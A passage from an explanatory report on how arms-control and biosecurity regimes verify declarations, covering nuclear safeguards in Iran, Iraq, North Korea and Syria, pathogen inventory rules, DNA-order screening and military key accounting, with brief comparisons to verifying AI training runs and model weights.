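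An OPCW inspection also has a different aim from a nuclear one. Inspectors check that the plant's activities match its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals that should not be there. Chemical plants turn their raw materials into other products, and the inspectors do not try to account for every kilogram.

Companies worry that inspectors will learn their recipes, customers or production costs. Managed access lets inspectors get an answer without seeing such secrets. The Convention sets out the method in most detail for challenge inspections, which one state can demand at a site in another. The host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers. It may let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening them all. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

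Chemical analysis can work on the same principle. OPCW inspectors can run an instrument in a "blinded" mode, where the software compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches. The inspectors learn whether a nerve agent or one of its precursors is present, but not what else the company makes. An AI developer would probably want similar protection for its code and model weights. But a host could use such protections to hide a violation, so inspectors need some say over which rooms they enter and which samples they test.

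### Iran since June 2025

Iran had restricted inspections well before the war. In February 2021 it stopped applying its Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information. Inspectors have not been inside Iran's centrifuge workshops since. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. IAEA (2025) reported that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and would not be able to restore it. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there.

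The agency therefore had a good estimate of Iran's enriched uranium when the bombing began on 13 June 2025. The total was 9,874.9 kg, most of it at low enrichment. The 440.9 kg enriched up to 60% contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Diplomats and journalists still use the 440.9 kg figure because nobody outside Iran has a newer one.

On the same day, Iran told the agency that it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and equipment. The agency replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of material out of a safeguarded site, according to IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a quarterly report issued that September. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. By 30 July it was reminding Iran that its goal was to check highly enriched uranium every month, so a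 check was already overdue.

Inspectors returned to undamaged facilities after the bombing. They visited the Bushehr power plant in late August, and on 9 September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for further inspections. The agency then gave notice of visits to four facilities in Tehran and seven more inspections at Isfahan, but at first Iran let inspectors into only a research reactor in Tehran. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in early construction that contained no nuclear material.

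None of these visits covered the bombed sites, where most of the concern lay. In its November 2025 report on the safeguards agreement, the IAEA said it had lost continuity of knowledge of the material Iran had previously declared at the damaged facilities. Eight days later Iran terminated the Cairo agreement. The agency warned in January that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material.

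Satellite pictures partly filled the gap. The IAEA's February 2026 report of the same title described regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. The pictures could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that they had been illegally attacked.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more. The IAEA's knowledge of undamaged sites also went out of date, as its February and June reports show. In February, the uncertainty about the size of the uranium stockpile was confined to the damaged facilities, but by June it extended to the whole country. The agency could still confirm in February that, as of late December, nobody was reprocessing spent fuel at two facilities in Tehran. By June it could no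 longer confirm this, although both facilities had escaped the bombing of June 2025.

The exception was Bushehr, which inspectors visited in early June and, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), again on 12–15 September. The agency had no access to any declared facility between those visits, according to the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. In November, the same four countries complained to the board that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, so inspections there provide little reassurance about uranium enriched to 60%.

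In November, Iran said it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and stressed that the agency had to keep what it learned confidential. The concern is understandable, since a list of containers and their locations would help someone choose targets. The agency had already responded to an earlier version of this argument by saying that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. The agency has offered to discuss special arrangements for the damaged sites, and the four Western powers quote its view that no technical obstacle now prevents a visit.

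The board's main sanction has been diplomatic. In September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the United Nations Security Council. Al-Monitor (2026) notes that the finding of non-compliance behind the vote dates from before the war and concerns uranium traces at undeclared sites, so even this vote was not a direct penalty for the loss of access.

The agency can sometimes still draw a conclusion about a country at war. In Ukraine, too, inspectors have been unable to verify some declared material, for reasons outside the government's control. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), says that the agency still drew a safeguards conclusion for Ukraine for 2025 and found no indication of a proliferation concern. The agency did not draw its broader conclusion, which also covers undeclared material. The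 Ukrainian authorities kept cooperating, and inspectors kept working where they could.

Inspectors have lost continuity of knowledge about the uranium in Iran, some of which may lie under rubble. That is not evidence that anyone has diverted it, but seals and old measurements can no longer replace a new inventory, and sampling would save little work. If the 440.9 kg were in containers of 25 kg each, there would be about 18, and any two could hold more than a significant quantity. Inspectors would first have to find the containers, then check 14 of the 18 to have a 95% chance of discovering that two were missing or empty.

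## How is something found that was never declared?

Sampling, seals and cameras all start from the operator's own list. They help inspectors establish that what a state has declared is true (correctness), but they help much less in establishing that it has declared everything it should (completeness). A country can mine or import uranium without reporting it, process it in a building that inspectors have never visited, and keep accurate accounts of everything else. Its MUF will look normal because the secret material never entered the accounts.

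### Iraq in 1991

The IAEA's standard agreement has always covered all the nuclear material in a state, but until 1991 inspectors spent nearly all their time on what states had declared. In Iraq they went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, to check the uranium fuel for its research reactors, and they always found it there. Iraqi scientists were using other buildings at the centre, which inspectors had no routine right to enter, to learn how to enrich uranium for a bomb.

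Iraq's main enrichment method used calutrons, machines that send a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. Uranium-235 is lighter than uranium-238 and curves more tightly, so it lands in a separate collector. American engineers had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned them because they needed so much electricity. Foreign analysts who suspected Iraq were mostly looking for centrifuges.

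After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to declare its nuclear programme and let inspectors go anywhere. Iraq left its uranium enrichment out of the declaration. That spring a defector told American officials about the calutrons Iraq used for this, and smears that inspectors took from surfaces at Tuwaitha contained enriched uranium that Iraq's declared work could not explain. Satellites photographed large round objects being moved between sites. On 28 June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military base at Fallujah, while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the calutrons nine days later. It played down its centrifuge programme for longer, and inspectors worked out the programme's size from foreign suppliers' records.

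After invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to extract bomb material from its declared reactor fuel, which the IAEA was checking. Iraq admitted this in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. The Gulf War interrupted the plan. Because the IAEA checked the fuel only every six months or so, Iraq might otherwise have finished before anyone noticed.

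Few countries will give inspectors the access that Iraq had to give after losing a war. In North Korea, the IAEA had only the ordinary rights of a safeguards agreement and still exposed a false declaration within months.

### North Korea in 1992

North Korea's agreement came into force in April 1992. The country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium at its Yongbyon site, all in March 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and took samples of the plutonium and the liquid waste.

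Laboratories could work out when North Korea had separated the plutonium because plutonium-241 decays into americium-241. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. If t is the number of years since separation, and the americium's own very slow decay is left out, then

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

Separated plutonium contains about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241 after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three. If North Korea had separated all the plutonium in March 1990, every sample from the middle of 1992 should have had about 12. Instead, the samples had several different ages, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

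The waste did not fit the declaration either. Fuel builds up more plutonium-240 the longer it stays in a reactor. When a plant dissolves a batch of fuel, the plutonium it recovers and the traces left in the waste should have the same proportion of plutonium-240. The proportions differed in North Korea's samples, so the plutonium and the waste came from different batches. There had to be undeclared waste, undeclared plutonium or both.

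American satellite photographs showed two apparent waste stores at Yongbyon that North Korea had not declared and had tried to disguise with soil and trees. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of the two sites, which its standard agreement allows when routine inspections do not give it enough information. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April. Inspectors never examined the sites under that request.

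The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium it left out. American intelligence agencies thought there might be enough for one or two bombs. The reactor's fuel rods could have narrowed the estimate, because their composition depended on where they had been in the core and for how long. In 1994 North Korea unloaded them without letting inspectors record their positions, which destroyed most of that evidence.

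### The Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, was the agency's main response to these two cases. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research on enrichment that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. The state must also describe every building on a nuclear site, so Iraq would have had to account for the rest of Tuwaitha.

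Inspectors also gain "complementary access". They can visit any building on a site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' notice if they are already there, to check that nothing is missing from the declaration. They can also ask to take samples at places the state has not declared. A state that cannot let them in has to try to offer an alternative, such as access to a neighbouring location.

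Inspectors take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with a cotton cloth, which they send to a laboratory that can analyse single particles. A speck of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across contains more than ten billion uranium atoms, enough to measure its isotopes. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, so a noticeably different figure means that the uranium is either enriched or left over from enrichment. The dust clings to clothes, tools and ventilation ducts and is very hard to remove completely. It can also mislead inspectors, because it may have come from somewhere else. Most of the highly enriched particles they found in Iran in 2003 had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan.

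The wider declarations required under an Additional Protocol can reveal undeclared work before anyone takes a sample. In 2004, soon after its Additional Protocol came into force, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium with lasers in 2000.

In states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of declared material, the misuse of declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state, according to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). To decide where to look, analysts work out each route by which a country could get material for a bomb and estimate how long it would take. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how experts from 13 countries and the European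 Commission helped define a model secret plant, with standard times for processing one significant quantity. Routes that take two years or less are called "near term", and short routes through sensitive material get the most attention.

Russia and some other governments worried that this approach would let the agency treat countries differently on the basis of foreign intelligence. The agency replied that it would use the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement, and that the approach gave it no new legal rights. By mid-2025 it had applied the latest version of the approach to 45 states, and in almost all of them the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell. Directing inspectors to the more likely places is sensible, but analysts may leave out a route because they think nobody would choose it, as the case of Iraq's calutrons shows.

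### What the IAEA is prepared to conclude

Each year the IAEA publishes a conclusion for each state, and its strength depends on what inspectors had the right to check. The strongest, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The agency draws this conclusion only if it has found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. In the table, the figures for the first two groups are from the EEAS for 2025, and the others are from the IAEA for 2024.

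| Type of state | Conclusion | States |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 63 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 31 |
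| Original small quantities protocol | None | 15 |
| NPT members with no comprehensive agreement in force | None | 3 |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | The particular items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
| The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT | Material at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreements allow | 5 |

The small quantities protocol is a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. Its original version, from 1974, suspends both the duty to send an initial report and the agency's right to inspect, so the agency has almost nothing to base a conclusion on. By mid-2025 the number of states with the original version had fallen to 13. The agency also has no conclusion for part of Iran's declared material.

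Even the broader conclusion is a judgement that the IAEA looked properly and found nothing. The agency promises "credible assurance" because absolute assurance is impossible. It does not claim to know whether the 94 states in the second and third rows have undeclared material.

### Uranium particles in Iran

Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, and Israel publicly accused Iran of keeping nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors used complementary access to take samples there and at two other undeclared locations, Varamin and Marivan. They found man-made uranium particles at all three.

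Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told its board in June 2025 that Iran had repeatedly given no answer, or no technically credible one, about where the particles came from, and had tried to clean up the locations. The board had asked for a full assessment the previous November, and the agency concluded that the three locations had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. It could not determine whether that material was still outside safeguards.

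The board found Iran non-compliant within days, but the questions were still unresolved at the end of 2025, and there was little prospect of an answer because inspectors were shut out of most of the country's nuclear sites. Dust samples had revealed work that ended nearly two decades before they were taken, but they did not lead inspectors to the missing uranium.

Grossi also complained that Iran had stopped applying modified Code 3.1, a rule that requires a state to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Under the older rule, a state could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, by which time the plant may be almost ready to run.

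### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a method that is stronger in theory, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and may then take up to 108 hours to let the team inside the site. During that time, inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles leaving the site.

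No state has publicly requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A government that suspects a secret plant usually has its evidence from spies or intercepted messages, and a request could expose those sources. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and a guilty state can say that it has been cleared. More than four days can pass before inspectors get access, which may be long enough to remove a small stock of chemicals. The target could also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own military sites.

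Supporters can argue that the threat of an inspection deters cheating even if no government requests one. That argument was more convincing in the Convention's early years. After nearly three decades, a government planning to cheat could reasonably expect that no other government would request an inspection.

### Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients, and the OPCW oversaw their removal and destruction. A special decision let inspectors visit any other site that a member state identified as part of the programme. In practice this was close to a standing right of challenge inspection, but it depended on member states knowing which sites to name.

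In 2014, an OPCW team began comparing Syria's declaration with interviews, documents and samples. The OPCW (2026) reports that it raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, counts 20 amendments to the declaration by October 2024, in which Syria acknowledged parts of the programme it had left out. For a decade, therefore, inspectors could show that the declaration was incomplete without finding most of what was missing.

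That changed after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Syria's new government says it has arranged 32 OPCW visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions at several undeclared locations, including aerial bombs and the type of rocket used at Ghouta. They also found chemicals, equipment and thousands more pages of records, according to the OPCW, quoted in Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*.

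Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame. The OPCW's director-general said the finds confirmed that the former government had withheld information and tried to mislead inspectors (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*). In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, which it had suspended in 2021 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). By September it had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026).

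The search for Syria's undeclared chemical weapons may never be complete. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today that he did not believe a fully accurate declaration was possible (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). Israeli air strikes had made it harder to trace what remained, and the OPCW had to evacuate its team in March because of the regional war.

Syria's secret nuclear programme was discovered in a similar way. Israel bombed a building in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor in 2007, and the CIA later released photographs taken inside it that showed a reactor. Syria cleared the wreckage and put up a new building. When IAEA inspectors visited in 2008, they found man-made uranium particles, which Syria blamed on Israeli missiles. The inquiry then stalled for years.

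In August 2026 Syria's new authorities let inspectors into several places, including a second site the authorities had identified themselves. This access allowed the IAEA to establish that the Assad government had failed to report a reactor under construction, a fuel factory and a fuel store (ABC News, *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). Grossi said the reactor had been nearly complete and could have produced material for weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). The board closed the inquiry on 9 September, almost two decades after it began, in a vote that Liechtenstein's *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear* (2026) reports was unanimous.

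### Would a hidden digital activity leave traces?

Particles and isotopes have no close digital equivalent. Computers record their activity, but whoever controls them can delete or edit the records, whereas North Korea could not change the rate at which plutonium decays. A copy of a model's weights also stays identical to the original however old it is, and anyone can change the date on the file.

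Buildings and purchases are more promising as ways to detect large activities. A big training run needs power and floor space that are hard to hide, and the chip suppliers would have records of their sales. This does not settle how well outsiders could find an undeclared data centre. Somebody who had stolen a trained model's weights would need much less equipment and might be able to rent it, so there might be no unusual building or purchase to find.

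Informants could expose either activity, since engineers who worked on a secret training run can describe it, just as Iraqi engineers described calutrons. Such evidence may come very late, as when the Syrian documents reached inspectors only after the government had fallen. If one person copies a file and tells nobody, no colleague can report it.

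## Can pathogens be counted, when they multiply?

A microbiologist can copy a culture of bacteria much as an engineer copies a file. A thief with the same skills could take a trace of a pathogen, grow more elsewhere and leave the original vial on the shelf. The United States therefore regulates laboratories mainly by controlling who has access to dangerous pathogens. It also requires them to keep inventories, though scientists and regulators disagree about how useful these are.

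### Why a quantity balance fails

A material balance works for plutonium because plutonium does not multiply and a bomb needs a certain minimum amount of it. Pathogens do multiply, and a weapon made from them needs no such minimum.

Suppose a vial contains a billion bacteria and someone steals a ten-thousandth of them. Laboratory counts of bacteria are far too imprecise to detect the loss. If the stolen cells double every hour, they need log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 doublings, or a little over 13 hours, to match the original vial. A single cell would need about 30 doublings, since 2^30 is about a billion. More precise measurement would help little, because if the laboratory could detect losses a thousand times smaller, the thief could take a thousandth as much and make up the difference with about ten more doublings. Growth rates vary, and viruses multiply only inside living cells, but in each case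 a theft too small to detect can still be grown into a large stock.

Even at a laboratory where nobody has stolen anything, a count of the pathogens would not match the records, because staff grow new cultures and sterilise old ones every week, and some cells die in the freezer.

The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 may be an example of regrowth. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist in charge of the flask, had sent the letters. Ivins died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. Scientific reviewers later found that the evidence did not prove the flask was the source. If it was, they said, somebody had used material from it to grow at least one more batch. In that case, the amount missing from the flask could have been tiny.

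### The argument over counting vials

In 2009, a year after Ivins's death, the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, published *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins*. It recommended that regulators stop making laboratories count vials of select agents, the pathogens that the government regulates most strictly. Every vial can be present even if someone has taken some of the pathogen, and the council thought that relying on such counts created "false security". It made an exception for shipments between sites, where both ends can check the number of containers. It also left the rules for toxins alone, because a toxin such as ricin cannot replicate, so a laboratory can track it by weight.

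Instead of counts, the council wanted laboratories to record which agents they have, where they keep them, who has access and when, and what the work is for. These records would cover frozen stocks and cultures in use, including those in Petri dishes and laboratory animals. The council also noted that guards can often detect nuclear material at some distance by its radiation, but no available technology could do this for pathogens.

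Regulators still require vials to be counted. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual*, a laboratory is accountable for each vial in long-term storage. After checking a box of rarely used specimens, staff may seal it with tamper-proof tape, much as nuclear inspectors seal a drum, and from then on check only the seal. But under the Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins*, inspectors can still have any box opened and every vial counted. The Program edited this guidance in September 2022 to strengthen material accountability, the opposite of what the council had advised.

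There is a reasonable case for counting vials. Taking a whole vial is the simplest kind of theft, and a count can reveal it. A shortage is worth investigating, and it gives investigators a particular agent, freezer and research group to start with. The council itself agreed that laboratory workers and emergency crews need to know what is in a building, so the dispute is only about quantities. But a correct count does not rule out that some of the agent has left the laboratory.

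Access controls have a different weakness, which is that they don't stop an approved scientist from stealing a pathogen. One proposed remedy is a two-person rule, under which nobody handles a select agent unobserved. Directors of the major American maximum-containment laboratories told the government that this could make the work more dangerous, because an observer with nothing else to do distracts the person working and adds time pressure. The council noted that even a careful observer might miss the theft of a minute amount. It preferred electronic identity cards and a log of everyone who enters and leaves.

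Such logs are better evidence of opportunity than of theft. The FBI used them to argue that Ivins had spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters went out. The logs could not show what he was doing there, and more than a hundred people had access to the flask or to samples from it.

### What the Federal Select Agent Program requires

The Program is based on a list of pathogens and toxins, including the causes of anthrax, plague, Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a laboratory that wants to hold one must register for a single location, specific agents and specific activities. Registration lasts at most three years, and the laboratory must name a "responsible official" who is physically present and accountable for compliance.

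Everyone with access to an agent needs government approval, based on an FBI check of criminal, immigration and other records. Under the regulations, anyone able to get hold of an agent has access, even if they never touch it. For the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, laboratories must also assess whether each person is suitable, continue to monitor them, and have colleagues report worrying behaviour. These laboratories also need at least three security barriers.

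A 2005 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations already required a log of every entry to rooms containing select agents, recording the person's name, any escort, and the date and time. Laboratories must also keep an inventory of stored stocks. They must audit it in full when they move a collection, when the scientist in charge of it arrives or leaves, and after a theft or loss. Transfers need advance approval, which gives the government a record of both sender and recipient. Inspectors can arrive without notice and copy any relevant records.

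The Federal Select Agent Program published these totals for 2024 in its most recent full annual report.

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 |
| People approved for access | 8,902 |
| People refused access | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Transfers approved | 231 |
| Reports of theft | 0 |
| Reports of loss | 9 |
| Reports of release | 273 |
| Reports of an agent identified in a diagnostic sample | 1,484 |

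The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88% of them on time. Inspections averaged slightly less than one per registered organisation.

A "release" means an agent escaped its primary containment or a worker was exposed to it, for example through a needle injury or an animal bite. Unregistered laboratories sent 190 of the 273 reports. Many of these laboratories test patient samples, and staff may handle a sample on an open bench before they know what it contains. Laboratories provided medical monitoring or treatment to 945 people after releases in 2024, and nobody fell ill. Most of those people worked outside the registered system, because pathogens, unlike plutonium, also arrive in sick patients and animals.

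### Losses that were mostly clerical

Under *§ 73.19* of the Code of Federal Regulations, a laboratory must report a theft or loss immediately, even if it later finds the material. A loss means only that the laboratory cannot account for something. There were nine losses in 2024. One laboratory recovered its material. In its summary of the year, the Federal Select Agent Program attributed the other eight losses to record-keeping errors and concluded that no material had gone missing. In some of these cases, staff had used or destroyed a vial without updating the inventory.

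Earlier reports to Congress contain similar cases. CDC's *Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents or Toxins*, which covers February 2003 to the end of 2006, lists 28 possible losses. Twelve involved incomplete shipments. In another ten, the laboratory could not account for vials, and investigators blamed poor record-keeping in all ten cases. Laboratories reported eight losses in 2018, according to government letters published in Judicial Watch's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs*, and the FBI found no link to a crime. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) lists 13 losses in 2020. Laboratories reported no thefts in 2018, 2020 or 2024.

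These results are reassuring about whole vials, but less so than they first appear. When a vial is missing and nobody recorded its destruction, investigators usually have to rely on notebooks, interviews and the lack of any sign of theft. A record-keeping error is then the most likely explanation, but they cannot confirm it by examining the vial. The absence of reported thefts is almost no evidence against someone having taken a trace and left the vial behind, since the laboratory would have had nothing to report.

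Frequent clerical errors may also delay the investigation of a real theft, because staff come to expect every shortage to be a mistake. The Program does sometimes act against poor record-keeping. According to Judicial Watch, a conservative group that obtains government records, the Program suspended a laboratory's registration in March 2021 over repeated inventory discrepancies. In 2024 the Program suspended nobody, but referred one organisation to investigators for breaking the rules on inventories and records.

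### Three inventory failures

Early in 2009, a spot check at the Army institute at Fort Detrick found 20 samples of a virus in a box that the database listed as holding 16. The institute stopped most of its work on select agents and spent about four months going through its freezers. It found that more than 9,000 of about 70,000 vials were missing from the database. Some were decades old, and many had been stored by scientists who had since left.

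The check showed that the database was wrong and gave the institute a better one. It could not show whether anyone had taken an unrecorded vial beforehand, because removing one would have brought the stock closer to the recorded number. An audit is now required whenever a lead scientist leaves, which should prevent a similar build-up of unrecorded vials.

The second case also involved a surplus. On 1 July 2014, staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were clearing a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland, when they found six sealed vials labelled as smallpox virus. They were among 327 vials in a collection that apparently dated from the mid-twentieth century. Under an international agreement, only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, are supposed to keep the virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found smallpox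 DNA in all six vials and grew live virus from two.

No current inventory listed the vials, so even a perfect count of the two official collections would have missed them. The labels gave the contents and a rough date, but no record showed who had handled the vials over the decades. The best evidence that nobody had used them was that the glass was still intact. This was a failure of completeness, like the undeclared nuclear sites in Iraq, although nobody seems to have been hiding the vials.

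A related gap is that the duty to report covers missing select agents more clearly than ones found unexpectedly. In January 2024 regulators proposed requiring reports of newly discovered select agents (Federal Register, 2024), but when they finished another set of changes that December, they left this one for a separate regulatory action. In 2024 the Program told the FBI of two cases in which select agents were found that were outside registered space or not listed in a laboratory's inventory.

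In December 2024, the state government of Queensland, Australia, announced that its public health virology laboratory in Brisbane could not account for 323 missing vials of virus. The laboratory had discovered the problem in August 2023. From its records, it could identify 98 vials of Hendra virus, which people can catch from horses, 2 of hantavirus and 223 of lyssavirus, the group that includes rabies. Officials linked the missing vials to a freezer failure in 2021, after which staff moved samples without completing the paperwork.

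The records therefore showed what was missing, but not whether staff had destroyed or misplaced the vials or a thief had taken them. The government said it had no evidence of theft and the public was at no apparent risk. Its health officials noted that the viruses would break down quickly outside a freezer. That is a good argument against accidental infection from discarded vials, but a weaker one against deliberate theft, because a thief could have kept them cold.

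### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A laboratory can now make some viruses without an existing sample. Companies make DNA to order from sequence files that customers send, and researchers have rebuilt viruses from pieces of DNA made this way. The sequences of many dangerous pathogens have been public for years, so governments can't keep track of every copy. But they can ask DNA manufacturers to check their orders and customers.

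A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous ones and verifies the customer's identity. If the sequence matches, an employee reviews the order and may ask what the customer wants it for. The company can refuse the sale or contact the authorities. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main industry group, agree to keep screening and customer records for at least eight years. Investigators can use those records to find out who bought a sequence, which they couldn't learn by counting vials.

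In the United States, the binding rules apply more firmly to synthetic genetic material than to orders for it. The select agent regulations cover synthetic genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, so a laboratory needs to register for it as it would for the virus. The agriculture department's version, *§ 121.17 Records* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an inventory of such material in long-term storage. A separate federal law makes it a crime to produce smallpox virus without authorisation.

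The health department's 2023 guidance on screening is voluntary. It recommends that from October 2026 suppliers check pieces as short as 50 DNA letters, instead of 200, because a customer could otherwise order a dangerous sequence in short fragments. In 2024 the White House announced that federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, shortly after that requirement was due to begin, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

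With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the suppliers' screening by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. They reported in 2024 that 36 had shipped the fragments, which were legal to sell. Each supplier knew only about its own sale, so customer records would not have exposed the pattern unless the companies had compared them.

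## How have governments kept account of secrets that can be copied?

Unlike a thief who steals a pathogen, who has to take at least a few cells, a spy can photograph a list of cipher keys and leave every page in the safe for the next inspection. Governments have still kept accounts of such secrets for decades. The accounts can show who was entrusted with a copy, but they cannot rule out other copies. The American system for cryptographic keys therefore relies heavily on replacing keys, so that a stolen copy soon stops being useful.

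### Why the books balance after a theft

Stealing plutonium reduces the plant's stock, but copying a file only adds a second file somewhere else. For a safe that holds one copy, the material balance is

MUF = 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0

both before and after the theft. Better measurement is no help, because the count was exact to begin with.

The Joint Security Commission, which reviewed American security rules after the Cold War, made the same argument in *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security* (1994). Defence contractors had to account for every Secret document they held. The commission saw no value in counting 100 documents in the morning and 100 in the evening if someone could copy them electronically at midday. Destruction certificates had the same flaw, since a thief could copy a document, leave the original in place and later destroy that original according to the rules.

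The accounting was also time-consuming. One contractor estimated that each classified document took 98 minutes of handling a year. Senior officials told the commission that they knew of no case in which document accounting had identified a spy. Investigators always seemed to conclude that missing documents had been destroyed by accident, much as they did with missing vials at pathogen laboratories. The commission recommended that the government stop tracking individual documents and rely on trustworthy staff.

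Some of this evidence was anecdotal, and much of it came from contractors who wanted to stop doing the work. A record of who held a document can still shorten a list of suspects, or show what a known spy could have read. But the commission was right about copying, and its argument applies equally to cryptographic keys, which the government still tracks. Unlike the design of a submarine, though, a key can be changed. If the records show which keys were in a burgled safe, the government can replace them the same day.

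### Numbered keys and named custodians

The US military calls its keys, cipher machines and related manuals communications security (COMSEC) material. A Department of Defense instruction (DoD, 2021) requires the armed services to keep an inventory of this material, maintain central records and check how well their units report incidents. The National Security Agency (NSA) oversees the central record offices and audits some of the accounts itself.

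The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) describes the daily routine of accounting for keys. Each item has a title and an edition, and most have a serial number. The commanding officer appoints an account manager, who obtains a signed receipt whenever a key changes hands. For the most closely tracked items, a central office follows each serial number from production to destruction. An earlier edition, *EKMS 1B*, explains how to conduct each account's twice-yearly inventory.

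Two people must generally be present whenever anyone handles a Top Secret key. Two cleared people must also destroy a printed key, normally within 12 hours after its period of use ends. If an item is missing and no record shows that anyone destroyed it or passed it on, the Navy considers it lost. This is stricter than the practice at pathogen laboratories. The system is still in use. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), a copy of a military inspection checklist, cites the same NSA policy manual as the 2021 instruction.

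The deadline for reporting an incident depends partly on how soon an enemy could use the key.
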